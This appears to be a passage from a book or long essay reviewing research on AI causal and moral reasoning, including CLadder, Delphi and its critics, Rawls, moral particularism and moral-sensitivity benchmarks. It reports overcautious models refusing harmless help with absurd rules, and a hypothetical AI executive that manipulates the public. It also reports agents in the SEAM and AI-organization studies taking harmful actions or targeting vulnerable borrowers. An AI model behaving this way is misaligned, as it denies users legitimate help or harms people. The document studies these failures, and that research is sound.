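A program with no causal model thus beat GPT-4 by almost 16 points overall. In one type of question, the right answer depended only on whether the wording was "does affect" or "does not affect". Clarke and colleagues also deleted the causal diagram and background from each question, which lowered the accuracy of five recent models by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. When they deleted probabilities needed to calculate the answer, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. Clarke and colleagues concluded that the models had most likely learned superficial patterns from the many copies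 of CLadder online.

The last column of the table is evidence against this as a full explanation. On counterfactuals with exact rules, the random forest did no better than chance, while the two reasoning models were right about 94 per cent of the time. The reasoning models may have picked up subtler patterns, but the ones the random forest used cannot explain these scores. The deletions are also hard to interpret, because many questions only require comparing two probabilities, and a model that knows something about the subject can often guess the missing diagram or the direction of an effect.

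Small changes in wording had large effects on GPT-5.2. It always answered one question correctly until the researchers removed "hard" from "hard-working", after which it was almost always wrong. But GPT-5.2 answered questions of this type correctly 75 per cent of the time without reasoning and 99 per cent of the time with it.

Clarke and colleagues also tried CounterBench, a separate test of counterfactual reasoning with abstract variable names. Every OpenAI model they tested, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning, scored between 48 and 53 per cent, about what guessing would achieve (50 per cent). The random forest scored 79 per cent. The OpenAI models' scores are hard to reconcile with *CounterBench* (2025), which reported 68 per cent for the much weaker Gemini 1.5 Flash, and 75.8 per cent for GPT-4o with a prompt that guided it through the steps. Clarke and colleagues asked for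 one-word answers, so the prompt or the scoring may explain much of the difference.

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that tests like CLadder supply the information needed to answer their questions. In a lawsuit over a drug, much of the work is finding out what information is needed. Before trusting any calculation, an expert has to ask whether doctors withheld the drug from frail patients.

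### Tests against human judgments

Other tests are about who or what caused a particular event. In one story, a merry-go-round horse can hold only one child. Suzy is already on it when Billy, who is not allowed to get on, climbs on too, and the horse breaks. The horse would not have broken with only one child on it, but most people say Billy caused the damage. As with the doctor who forgot a prescription and the neighbour who had the same tablets, people's judgments about causes depend partly on what someone ought to have done.

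In *MoCa*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) collected 144 such stories about causes and 62 moral dilemmas from 24 cognitive science papers. They asked 25 people a yes-or-no question about each and classed the majority view as yes, no or ambiguous. GPT-4 matched this classification for 43 per cent of the causal stories and 42 per cent of the moral dilemmas. Always answering "ambiguous" would have matched 47 per cent of the dilemmas.

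Because the original experiments had varied factors such as whether someone broke a rule or whether a death was avoidable, Nie and colleagues could also estimate how much each factor mattered. The factors affected the models' answers quite differently from people's. A model that matched people's answers more often could still do so for different reasons. Nie and colleagues measured "agreement" instead of "accuracy" because people's intuitions about causes and morals may be wrong.

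*Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) instead used a philosophical definition of causation as the standard. Its questions were about chains of events in which one event can block another, as when the first fire destroyed the house before the second could. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking got 14 of 25 questions fully right and OpenAI's o3-mini got two, though both had to answer without writing out their reasoning. Philosophers disagree about the right definition, so some answers marked wrong may be defensible.

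### The part of Pearl's argument that still holds

Pearl was right that no learning method can extract information that its data and assumptions do not contain. The hospital records in the drug case were consistent both with the drug killing patients and with it having no effect, and we could not learn from them which is true by using a larger network or a better training objective.

A causal diagram can supply the causal information missing from the records if they cover every common cause. Emadi shows that when some common causes are hidden, many causal questions can remain unsettled even if we know the diagram. A model trained on every drug trial may still be unable to determine whether a particular patient would have lived under a different treatment.

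But a system trained to predict may be able to learn more than associations, depending on what it predicts and whether it can act. A language model that has read the medical literature and the doctors' testimony as well as the hospital's records might propose the right causal diagram and carry out the back-door adjustment. Its answer, like an expert's, would depend on whether the doctors had described their prescribing accurately.

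## Delphi, a model trained on 1.7 million moral judgments

Knowing what causes what does not settle what is right or wrong, so researchers have also trained programs directly on people's moral verdicts. The best known is Delphi, which a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington put online in October 2021. Visitors could type in any situation and get a verdict, and they submitted more than four million queries. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes how the team built and tested Delphi. The team published an updated account, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025.

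### How a description becomes a verdict

Delphi is built on T5, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The researchers started from a version of T5 with extra training on common-sense questions, because judging an act often requires knowing what it will lead to. They then trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, 1.7 million descriptions with moral verdicts from crowdworkers, people paid to do small tasks online.

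Most of the Norm Bank comes from an earlier dataset, Social Chemistry. It contains 292,000 rules of thumb, such as "it is kind to protect the feelings of others", which crowdworkers wrote about 104,000 everyday situations from sources such as an advice column and the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?". Jiang and colleagues turned these rules into about 1.45 million training items by adding context, rewording statements as questions, or reversing a rule and recording the answer as "no". Delphi is therefore based on far fewer than 1.7 million separate human judgments.

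Given a query, Delphi generates a class (good, bad or a matter of personal discretion) and a short phrase such as "it's rude". Training of this kind minimizes

−Σ log p(j|s)

where s is a description, j is the recorded verdict, and the sum runs over all the training items. Like a program fitted to court rulings, Delphi thus estimates the probability of a verdict given a description. But it shows the user only one verdict. If seven raters call an act rude and three call it okay, the three who disagreed disappear from view.

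### How well the verdicts match people's

Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi was right on 92.8 per cent of new items from the Norm Bank. This appears to be the average of its scores on open questions (91.2 per cent) and yes-or-no statements (94.3 per cent), which measure how often a majority of three crowdworkers found its answer plausible. On open questions, the class Delphi chose matched the recorded one 80.4 per cent of the time, or 93.5 per cent if "good" and "discretionary" counted as the same answer. With those two merged, always giving the more common answer would have scored 66.1 per cent.

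A smaller version of the model reached 86.9 per cent with only 0.1 per cent of the training data, about 1,400 items. So few examples can hardly have taught it what lying or kindness is, so it had probably learned much of what it needed from ordinary text. As in the welfare-benefit experiments, a better choice of cases made up for a smaller number. Training on simple descriptions such as "ignoring" gave 87.1 per cent, while a sample one seventh the size that also included descriptions like "ignoring a phone call from my friend" gave 89.7 per cent.

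The researchers compared Delphi with OpenAI models that are now several generations old. GPT-3 scored 60.2 per cent without examples and 82.8 per cent with 30 examples in the prompt, and GPT-4 scored 79.5 per cent without examples. Delphi had an advantage because it had learned from the Norm Bank how the raters use their labels.

A harder test used 259 situations that the researchers wrote by adding details to simple acts. Delphi's verdict on killing a bear was "wrong", which changed to "okay" if the purpose was to save a child, but not if it was to please one. Its verdict on mowing the lawn at night was negative, except in the middle of nowhere. Delphi was right in 88.7 per cent of the situations, compared with 75.4 per cent for GPT-3 when given three examples and 72.6 per cent when given 30. When an added detail shifted people's judgments, it always shifted Delphi's in the same direction,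 though often by a different amount.

The researchers changed one detail at a time, so the test shows that the purpose of an act affected Delphi's verdicts. Some of what Delphi had learned also carried over to other tasks. After 100 further examples about duties and excuses, it was tested on groups of four near-identical cases. It classified all four correctly in 49.6 per cent of the groups, compared with 24.7 per cent for the common-sense model on which it was built.

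### Errors and biases

Details that should make no difference also changed Delphi's verdicts. Its verdict on genocide changed from "wrong" to "okay" if the genocide created jobs. Torturing a cat in secret was "cruel", but torturing one "if others don't see it" was "okay". Practising the drums was okay at 12.15 and rude at 12.30. Jiang and colleagues observed that words that usually accompany good actions could reverse the verdict on a terrible one. The word "represented" similarly reversed the Strasbourg networks' predictions.

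To measure social bias, the researchers combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people, which gave 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3 per cent overall and 6.1 per cent of those about groups defined by wealth or class. When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the overall rejection rate fell to 0.2 per cent. Without "should", a statement can be read as a description of the world, and many poor people cannot exercise their rights. Some of the original rejections may therefore have come from misreading the statements rather than from prejudice.

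The raters were mostly educated white Americans, and Delphi was right about some customs in other cultures but wrong about others. It judged kissing someone on the cheek as a greeting to be normal in France and rude in Vietnam, but it judged eating with the left hand to be normal in India, where the custom is to avoid it.

### Rawls's procedure

Jiang and colleagues based their approach on the work of the philosopher John Rawls. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), Rawls proposed collecting people's considered judgments about particular cases and looking for principles that would produce the same judgments. He wanted the judgments to come from informed and reasonable people who had nothing to gain from the outcome, had examined the case carefully and felt sure of their answer.

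In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls argued that ethics has to work "from both ends", so that principles can also correct judgments. Suppose most people in a town see nothing wrong with refusing to rent a flat to a Roma family, but also believe that nobody should suffer for their ancestry. They have to give up one of these views. Rawls used the term *reflective equilibrium* for the state a person reaches after revising both their principles and their judgments until they fit together.

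Jiang and colleagues present Delphi as a large-scale version of the 1951 procedure. They chose to start from examples partly because they thought AI systems applied abstract rules badly. That reason is weaker now that language models can often apply a written rule correctly. Their other reason was that learning from many people's verdicts reduces the influence of the researchers' own values, though they admit they could not avoid making some value choices themselves.

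Delphi carries out only part of the procedure Rawls described, which ends with principles that people can state, apply to new cases and criticize. Delphi's training produces 11 billion numerical parameters instead of such principles. The researchers also did not select raters who met Rawls's conditions, and a verdict that someone gave in a few seconds for a small payment may not be a considered judgment.

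### Two attempts to add principles

Jiang and colleagues also tried to add the second half of Rawls's method. To train a new model, Delphi+, they selected 78,131 queries from the public website, most of them about gender, race and other social identities. Crowdworkers corrected Delphi's answers, and the researchers added the results to the training data. Delphi+ rejected 0.7 per cent of statements about rights, down from 1.3 per cent for Delphi, and its accuracy on the Norm Bank was almost unchanged. The rejection rate fell from 6.1 to 2.0 per cent for groups defined by wealth or class, but rose from 0.2 to 0.4 per cent for religious groups.

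In this experiment, the researchers chose their questions out of a concern for justice, but crowdworkers still supplied the answers, so a prejudice that most of them shared would have remained in those answers.

The second system, Delphi-Hybrid, includes explicit rules. They are based on ten principles that the philosopher Bernard Gert thought most thoughtful people follow, such as not killing, causing pain or deceiving. The system rephrases a query, splits it into parts and collects Delphi's verdict on each version and part. It adds the verdicts that follow from the rules and marks every pair of verdicts that contradict each other. It then chooses which verdicts to keep by maximizing

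Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ xᵢⱼ, where xᵢⱼ ≤ 2 − xᵢ − xⱼ

Here xᵢ is 1 if the system keeps verdict i and 0 if not, and wᵢ is the verdict's weight. For each contradictory pair, xᵢⱼ can be 1 only if the system drops at least one of the two verdicts. The answer is the majority verdict among those it keeps. Delphi's verdicts on the query and its paraphrases have a weight of 3, while its verdicts on parts of the query and the verdicts from the rules have a weight of 1.

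Suppose Delphi approves of genocide that creates jobs but condemns the same act in two paraphrases, and two rules also condemn it. Keeping all five verdicts scores 3 + 3 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 11. Dropping the approval loses 3 points but gains 4 by resolving four contradictions, for a score of 12, so the system drops the approval and condemns the act.

Delphi-Hybrid was 3.7 points more accurate than Delphi on difficult queries from the public, but 2 points less accurate on the Norm Bank. Users can also see which verdicts Delphi-Hybrid kept and change a rule they disagree with.

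But Delphi's judgments can outweigh the rules. If Delphi had approved of both paraphrases as well, dropping the two rules would have scored 9 + 6 = 15, more than any other choice. The system would then have approved of genocide because Delphi consistently did. In reflective equilibrium, by contrast, a principle can overturn a judgment that nearly everyone shares.

### The critique by Talat and colleagues

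In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022), Talat, Blix and colleagues argued that models like Delphi would be unsafe however accurate they became. They pointed out that even a perfectly trained model could only reproduce the answers that a particular group of people gave at a particular time. They also noted that some of those answers aren't moral judgments. For example, Delphi called drinking soy milk "bad" for someone with a soy allergy, which is a judgment about health. In an earlier version, *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), they questioned whether the data were as diverse as Delphi's makers had claimed, given how many of the raters were white Americans.

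Their second objection is that an average of opinions is not an ethical position. A crowd's average guess of an ox's weight can come close to the truth, but Talat and colleagues deny that moral questions have similarly checkable answers. Majorities once accepted slavery, and in parts of Europe majorities still hold hostile views of Roma people. Such views change because people challenge them, but nobody can argue with an average or hold it responsible.

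They also reject the claim that Delphi only describes what people think. Calling an act wrong means saying that people ought not to do it, so a program that makes such judgments is normative, whatever its makers intend.

Jiang and colleagues replied that reporting moral opinions is different from endorsing them. The World Values Survey, for example, has published the moral views of people in many countries since 1981 without endorsing any of them. Jiang and colleagues oppose using Delphi as a source of moral advice.

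The comparison with a survey works only in part. A survey reports what share of which population holds a view, while Delphi gives a single verdict and does not mention the raters. Jiang and colleagues call "people think abandoning babies is bad" a descriptive statement and "abandoning babies is bad" a prescriptive one, and Delphi's answers have the second form. The researchers also used Delphi's verdicts as a standard for choosing the most morally acceptable sentences for computer-written stories. Reporting the spread of answers and who gave them would largely meet this objection, but would not show which answer is right.

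Jiang and colleagues take no position on whether moral truths exist. If such truths exist, averaging many judgments might approach them, just as averaging people's guesses can approach the number of marbles in a jar. If not, the average could still be a rough first description of the morality that people have constructed.

The marble argument depends on what kind of errors people make. Suppose there is a true answer on some scale, and each of n raters misses it by a shared bias b plus an independent individual error with variance σ². The expected squared error of their average is then

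b² + σ²/n

Adding raters shrinks the second term but not the first. If a million raters shared a prejudice, their average would be a very precise estimate of the prejudiced answer. So even someone who believes in moral truth needs another way to detect shared errors, and Rawls used principles for this.

Talat and colleagues also objected that conflicting judgments cannot form a consistent ethical standard. Jiang and colleagues answered that moral philosophers routinely start from conflicting intuitions and work towards consistent principles. This is a good defence of Rawls's method, but Jiang and colleagues concede that Delphi does not resolve inconsistencies as these philosophers require.

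### When people cannot give reasons either

It may seem unfair to demand reasons from Delphi if people also judge first and look for reasons afterwards. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and two colleagues reported evidence of this in 2000. They told students about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who sleep together once on holiday, use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Only 20 per cent of the students said at first that this was all right. An interviewer then challenged the others' reasons, for example by reminding them of the contraception. By the end 32 per cent approved, and many of the rest said something like "I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong". Haidt called this *moral dumbfounding* and concluded that quick intuitions usually drive moral judgment.

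According to *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, the study also included a dilemma about a man who must steal to save a loved one, and Haidt and his colleagues expected the students to weigh reasons on both sides of it. *Moral judgment as information processing* reviews further evidence that people's moral judgments bias their later reasoning, such as their reasoning about whether a legal procedure was fair.

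*Just wrong?* (McHugh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) points out that the original study had just 30 participants and never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* (Royzman, Kim and Leeman, 2015) argued that the students did have reasons. Many people do not believe that sex between siblings would leave the relationship unharmed, even if the story says it did. The students may have been too polite to repeat this answer after the interviewer had ruled out harm. Others may think that incest is wrong in itself, which is also a reason. When Royzman and colleagues took such beliefs into account, their estimate of dumbfounding fell to about zero.

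McHugh and colleagues replied that Royzman's criteria for excluding participants who had reasons wrongly excluded half of them. With criteria that wrongly excluded fewer than 10 per cent, some participants still condemned the act and admitted they had no reason. Dumbfounding therefore seems to be real but less common than Haidt suggested.

McHugh helped develop a theory that explains dumbfounding and makes people seem more like Delphi. *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)* proposes that people learn to class acts as wrong through repeated examples. Because incest is taboo, they hear that it is wrong but rarely hear anyone discuss why, so they learn the verdict without a reason. Delphi also learned almost entirely from verdicts without reasons.

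Even if people often judge this way, that does not justify their verdicts, just as a judge's sympathy for a defendant does not justify her ruling. Most people also see the lack of a reason as a problem, and some of Haidt's students changed their minds. Delphi's verdicts can also change when someone adds a reason to the query, but adding "if it creates jobs" changed its verdict on genocide much as adding "to save a child" changed its verdict on killing a bear.

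### Learning morals without principles

Some philosophers doubt that good moral judgment needs principles. Jonathan Dancy, the leading defender of *moral particularism*, argues in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004) that a fact can count in favour of an act in one case and be irrelevant, or even count against it, in another. For example, having borrowed a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to him, but not if you discover that he stole it from the library. In Dancy's view, a person of good judgment has learned from experience to see what matters in each new case, and no set of principles captures what she knows.

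If Dancy is right, Delphi's inability to state principles is not in itself a defect. He describes the kind of skill Delphi shows in handling the bear, where the importance of a child's presence depends on what the child needs. The linear program that Aletras and colleagues trained on Strasbourg judgments could not have learned this skill, because each phrase always moved the score in the same direction. In a network with hidden layers, one detail can reverse the effect of another.

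Dancy suggested that neural networks might show how people learn morals without principles, and the philosopher Marcello Guarini tested the idea in 2006. He trained small networks on descriptions of one person killing another or letting them die, with motives such as revenge or self-defence and consequences such as saving many lives. He labelled each case "acceptable" or "unacceptable" but gave the networks no principle. The trained networks gave the expected verdict on many new cases. This is probably the best evidence for particularism from machine learning, because Guarini knew exactly what information he had given the networks.

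Guarini concluded that one can classify some cases without consulting principles, but that principles best explain how people *reclassify* them. Suppose a doctor thinks that if a dying patient requests it, she may let him die but may not give him a lethal injection. A colleague objects that the patient's wishes and suffering are the same in both cases. To decide whether to revise either verdict, the doctor has to ask whether the difference between killing and letting die matters, and her answer will affect her view of many other cases. A programmer could retrain a network with one verdict changed, but would still have to decide which other verdicts should change too.

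Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith raised a more general objection in 2000. They argued that people can learn from old cases how to judge new ones only if right acts have a pattern in common, and that such a pattern would be a principle. Particularists can answer that the pattern may be too complicated for anyone to state. A trained network, for example, can follow a pattern that nobody has put into words.

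But a fact that counts for a decision in some cases and against it in others may still follow a simple rule, as the distance to the hospital did in Bench-Capon's welfare benefit. Bench-Capon could tell that his networks had missed that rule because he had written it himself. A particularist has no such rule to test a network against, and must rely on people's judgments about each new case.

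## Moral situations unlike any in the training data

Stuart Armstrong's *Beyond the human training distribution* describes a new case that most people would be unsure how to judge. A company trains an AI chief executive on past business decisions and the changes in share price that followed. The AI then has the company make semi-sentient teddy bears, partly grown from cloned human brain tissue, which serve as companions and personal assistants. It hands out prototypes at the annual shareholder meeting, having planned everything that follows. The public dislikes the idea, the government bans further production, and the company closes for good. The shareholders now own the only such teddies in existence, which bring them prestige, listen to them sympathetically and run their social media accounts so well that the shareholders become popular.

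The AI is manipulative but breaks no law. Armstrong himself felt that he needed more time and information, and that he might decide either way.

### Four kinds of novelty

The plan is new in at least four ways, and a correct judgment would mean something different in each.

A case in which executives manipulate the public and enrich their shareholders by getting their company banned combines familiar features in a new way. Executives have done each of these things before, but probably none has done both by getting the company banned. A correct answer gives each feature the weight it has in other cases. There is usually a correct answer, or at least a narrow range of them, and researchers can look for it by asking people, as they did when they tested Delphi on killing a bear to save a child.

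The relation between the share price and the shareholders' interests has also changed. In the training data, a falling share price meant that the shareholders were losing, but here the price falls to zero and they may gain. If the aim was always to benefit the shareholders, there is a correct answer, which depends on whether the teddies are worth more to them than what they lost on the shares. Armstrong calls this unexpected but not a moral surprise. Richens and Everitt's theorem concerns changes of this kind, in which the facts change and the values stay fixed.

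No past business decision depended on whether the product contained brain tissue, so a program could give that feature any weight without making an error on the training data. A correct answer may still follow from something people already believe. If they think that causing suffering always needs a justification, they need to work out whether the teddies can suffer. Someone who thinks human tissue deserves respect in itself will object even if they can't. Both beliefs come from medicine and the treatment of animals, which a file of business decisions would not cover.

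Finally, some of our concepts may no longer apply. We own objects, keep animals but give them some legal protection, and grant rights to persons. A teddy with part of a human brain fits none of these categories well. Philosophers who believe in objective moral truths would expect a correct answer even here, but nobody could check a program's answer against it. Others would say that there is no correct answer until people decide how to extend the concepts.

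The philosopher Seth Lazar, who runs a laboratory that tests the moral reasoning of language models, uses a weaker standard. He explains in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* (2026) that his group judges whether a response to a dilemma is reasonable, without assuming that there is one right answer. A reasonable response is well argued and falls within the range that a society with many moral views can accept. This standard can rule out some answers about the teddies without selecting one.

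### Theories that agree until the cases become extreme

Unfamiliar cases are a problem partly because moral theories that fit the familiar ones can lead to different judgements about the rest, as the blogger Scott Alexander argued in *The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life* (2018). He compared this to the way people with a strong grip tend to have strong arms, though the person with the strongest grip usually doesn't have the strongest arms. Someone who cares only about pleasure and someone who cares only about obeying God can agree that we should give to charity and not steal from the poor. Taken to the extreme, however, the first view leads to a universe full of drugged rats, and the second to endless songs of praise.

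An invented example shows the problem for a program that learns from verdicts. One rule scores an act by how much enjoyment it adds to people's lives, and another by how much it helps them achieve their goals. An act is acceptable under a rule if its score is positive.

| Act | Enjoyment | Goals |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching a neighbour the piano | 5 | 4 |
| Cooking for a sick friend | 2 | 2 |
| Breaking a promise | −2 | −3 |
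| Stealing a bicycle | −4 | −4 |
| Giving a volunteer a drug that brings lifelong bliss and ends all ambition | 100 | −20 |

On the first four acts, the rules give the same verdicts and the same ranking, and the correlation between their scores is 0.99. They disagree about the drug. A mixture of the two rules, with weight w on enjoyment and 1 − w on goals, also fits the first four verdicts, whatever value w has between 0 and 1. The mixture gives the drug a score of

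100w − 20(1 − w) = 120w − 20

which is positive if w is above one sixth. The past verdicts contain no information about w, so they cannot settle whether to give the volunteer the drug.

A program that chooses actions is more likely to run into this problem than one that only judges them. An AI chief executive that searches thousands of plans for the highest score will tend to find plans like the drug, which score extremely well on the rule it has learned but badly on other rules that fit the same data.

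Philosophers deliberately seek out such cases. In 1974 Robert Nozick asked whether we would plug into a machine that could give us any experience we wanted. He expected us to refuse, and took this as evidence that we care about more than our experiences. If he was right, extreme cases are the best way to find out which rule people hold, as long as we can trust people's reactions to them.

### No vehicles in the park

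Courts regularly face cases that a rule's drafters did not foresee. H. L. A. Hart's example is a rule that bans vehicles from a public park. The rule clearly covers an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it covers roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Hart called this *open texture*, the property that Bench-Capon's sharply defined welfare benefit only seemed to have. No drafter can eliminate open texture, because nobody can foresee everything that might turn up in a park.

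Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, replied in 1958 that even the clear cases depend on the purpose of the rule. Suppose some veterans want to put a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in any ordinary sense, but it wouldn't disturb the quiet of the park or endanger anyone.

Judges often extend a rule to new cases by looking at its purpose. In *Garner v Burr* (1951), an English farmer put wheels on a poultry shed and towed it along a road behind his tractor. The law required vehicles to have pneumatic tyres, and the shed had none. The magistrates thought the shed was not a vehicle. The appeal court held that it was, because the law was meant to protect the roads from damage.

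Other values can limit this method. In *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), the US Supreme Court overturned a man's conviction for moving a stolen aeroplane between states. He had been convicted under a law about stolen "motor vehicles". The law's purpose applied equally well to aeroplanes, but Justice Holmes wrote for the Court that a criminal law should give fair warning in words that ordinary people understand, and that "vehicle" made them think of something that runs on land.

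A program trained on the outcomes of past prosecutions would have no record of these purposes, and probably no poultry sheds either.

### Exceptions to everyday rules

Outside the law, people also use a rule's purpose to judge exceptions to it. *When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022) introduces MoralExceptQA, a test for language models based on psychological studies of these judgments. The test contains 148 short stories about breaking one of three rules, and the judgments of several hundred people in the United States.

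One rule forbids jumping a queue. Of the people asked, 88 per cent would let a diabetic who urgently needed sugar go first, but only 5 per cent would do so for a traveller whose flight left in three hours. Another rule forbids damaging other people's property. The third, which was new to everyone, is a summer camp's ban on cannonball jumps into its pool. In some stories the camp bans them because the splashes would ruin the children's art, and in others because the noise would distract the children. One small girl makes a big splash but no noise. When the ban was meant to protect the art, only 32 per cent would let her jump.

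The researchers counted the majority's view as correct. For InstructGPT, an OpenAI model of the time, they also tried a series of prompts that asked about the purpose of the rule and who would gain or lose, before asking for a verdict. The F-score in the last column penalises a program that gives the same answer to everything:

| Program | Per cent correct | F-score |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 48.8 | 0.49 |
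| Always "no" | 60.8 | 0.46 |
| Delphi | 61.3 | 0.49 |
| InstructGPT | 64.4 | 0.54 |
| InstructGPT with guiding questions | 66.1 | 0.64 |

Even with the guiding questions, InstructGPT got only about eight more stories right than a program that never allowed an exception. Its answers to the guiding question about the rule's purpose were less accurate than guessing, and 79 per cent of its explanations for its verdicts cited the literal rule without mentioning what was special about the story. Almost all of Delphi's errors came from applying a rule that people would have broken.

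These models are long out of date, but some newer ones also enforce rules too rigidly. Lazar describes a 2026 study in which he and two colleagues asked models to help users get around unjust, absurd or illegitimate rules in cases where helping would harm nobody. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate whether or not the rule deserved to be obeyed. xAI's Grok made the opposite mistake, helping with many harmful requests too. Claude and Gemini were better at telling the two kinds of request apart. Lazar blames the way companies train models to follow rules, not a lack of ability. If he is right, a model may recognise that an exception is justified and still refuse to help.

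### How new the test cases are

Both tests mostly rearrange familiar features. Other researchers have tried to measure how far a model's moral training carries over to new situations.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models*, argue that models do well on a new situation only if they have trained on similar ones. They trained two models on situations with moral judgments, partly from Social Chemistry, the main source of Delphi's data. For each new situation, they drew a random sample of training situations and gave each a score:

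score = similarity × P(recorded judgment | training situation)

Here similarity compares the model's internal representations of the new situation and the training situation, and the second factor measures how well the model has learned the training situation. For 97 to 99.8 per cent of new situations, the model was more likely to apply judgments from the higher-scoring half of the sample than from the lower-scoring half. When the model had to state a rule of thumb instead of a judgment, the figure was 91 to 93 per cent.

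This is weaker evidence than it seems. A common judgment such as "it's wrong" is fairly probable for almost any situation. Training situations with that judgment therefore score higher, and the model is also likely to judge the new situation the same way, even if the two situations have nothing in common. A good human judge would also treat similar cases alike, so the result does not show that the models relied on superficial similarities.

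Another of the study's experiments supports its argument better. The researchers trained a small network to sort situations by the kind of moral concern they raise. Throwing a child out of his own birthday party and hiding a cannabis habit from one's mother both fall under respect for authority, although the descriptions have little in common. The network was much less accurate on new situations than on those it had trained on. More training data hardly helped, though it helped a similar network a great deal in learning to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. But the network was a version of BERT, like those tested on the Strasbourg cases, so the result may not hold for larger models.

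An and Du (2026) report a more encouraging result in *MoralReason*. They started with 680 dilemmas and had Claude Sonnet 4 reason through each one as a utilitarian, who wants the best outcome; a deontologist, who follows duties; and a virtue ethicist, who asks what a good person would do. In one dilemma, a soldier finds a wounded enemy who will soon be able to fight again. The utilitarian answer was to kill him, and the other two answers were to spare him.

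An and Du kept the 171 dilemmas on which the theories disagreed. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 119 of these, rewarding it for choosing what one theory recommends and for using that theory's vocabulary. They then tested it on 50 others with a prompt that mentioned no theory. Three scores, which add up to 1, measure how closely the model's choices match each theory. Training on utilitarian answers raised the utilitarian score from 0.207 to 0.964. Training on deontological answers raised that score by 0.450, to 0.657. Training on virtue ethics brought no gain.

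An and Du call the 50 test dilemmas out-of-distribution, meaning only that the model had not trained on them. The test dilemmas came from the same dataset as the training ones and had the same two-option format, and the same model supplied the "correct" answers for both. Each reported score is also the model's highest on the test dilemmas at any point in training. The deontological score peaked halfway through and then fell. The scores come from an exponential formula, so a gain of 0.757 does not mean that the model changed its answer on about three quarters of the dilemmas.

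The experiment still shows that a model can apply a theory to new combinations of familiar features. But An and Du rewarded both the choice and the vocabulary, so it cannot show whether reasons generalize better than verdicts. Experiments in 2026 compared the two directly.

### Noticing what matters

All these tests present the relevant facts in a few sentences. In the company's files, the line about brain tissue might be one of thousands about fabric, batteries and shipping. Picking out the facts that matter morally is a separate skill, which researchers call *moral sensitivity*.

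Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, tested how well language models identify the morally relevant features of a situation. They ran two experiments with 12 stories each. Six models and members of the public listed the relevant features of each story, and about 590 other people chose the better of two lists without knowing who had written them. In the first experiment, which used published stories, four of the six models beat the public. In the second, the researchers used unpublished stories, removed morally loaded words and surrounded the relevant facts with irrelevant details. None of the models beat the public this time, and three did significantly worse. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that a rater would prefer Claude 3.7 Sonnet's list to the human one about 41 per cent of the time. Professional philosophers did no better than the public.

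The test put the models at a slight disadvantage, because the researchers had picked the best of several human answers to each story. It was also small, and the models date from 2024 and early 2025.

A larger test led to a more favourable conclusion. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) had eight newer models list the relevant features of 1,000 stories. They then added irrelevant details, emotional anecdotes or unrelated chats to the stories and asked again. The average similarity between a model's two sets of lists was between 0.80 and 0.86 (1 means identical content), compared with between 0.57 and 0.69 for unrelated stories. Lazar, who worked on both studies, concludes that moral sensitivity to written stories seems basically solved, but says the test may be too easy.

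The researchers acknowledge that a model could pass by giving the same generic list every time. A model that missed a feature both with and without the distractions would also pass. And the stories were based on a standard list of moral concerns, such as harm, fairness and loyalty, so every relevant feature was one that people already knew to be relevant.

A model can also list the same features and still change its verdict. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) found in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* that irrelevant material could shift models' moral judgments by more than 30 per cent. Kilov and his colleagues took their emotional anecdotes from this study.

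In these experiments, the researchers asked the models to look for moral features or to make a moral judgment. An AI chief executive would have to notice such features while doing other work. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that carry out tasks on a computer by reading the screen. The agents refused to take a harmful action when the harm was stated, but often took it when the only evidence of harm was on a page they came across. When the decisive fact was in a record that every agent opened, they still took the harmful action in 39 to 63 per cent of runs, depending on the settings. When it was in an email that the agents did not need for the task, they hardly ever opened it, and took the harmful action in 93 to 99 per cent of runs. An agent opened the email in nine runs, and stopped in eight of them.

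Dividing up the work can make this worse. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) describes a task in which AI agents had to raise a lender's profits. Single agents considered the ethics of the whole plan and often refused to target vulnerable borrowers. In a team, the agents responsible for financial projections or market research never saw the ethical problem. Some of the others saw it but added a caveat to the plan instead of blocking it. An AI chief executive that assigned the teddies' biology and their marketing to different agents might have the same difficulty.

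### Extending values as people do

Armstrong argues that a superintelligent AI would meet cases like the teddies all the time, so it must learn to extend moral values much as people do. People usually do this without disaster. For example, hardly anyone would conclude that hacking the stock ticker is the right way to raise the share price.

Armstrong concedes that people's conclusions may depend on which analogy occurs to them first, or on how they heard about the case. The American constitution did not say what a president should do if states tried to leave the union. When several did in the winter of 1860–61, President James Buchanan concluded that they had no right to leave but that the federal government had no power to stop them by force. His successor, Abraham Lincoln, sent troops. Armstrong also thinks people are more likely than AIs to reach conclusions that are actively evil, as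 slave owners did when they extended the concept of property to human beings.

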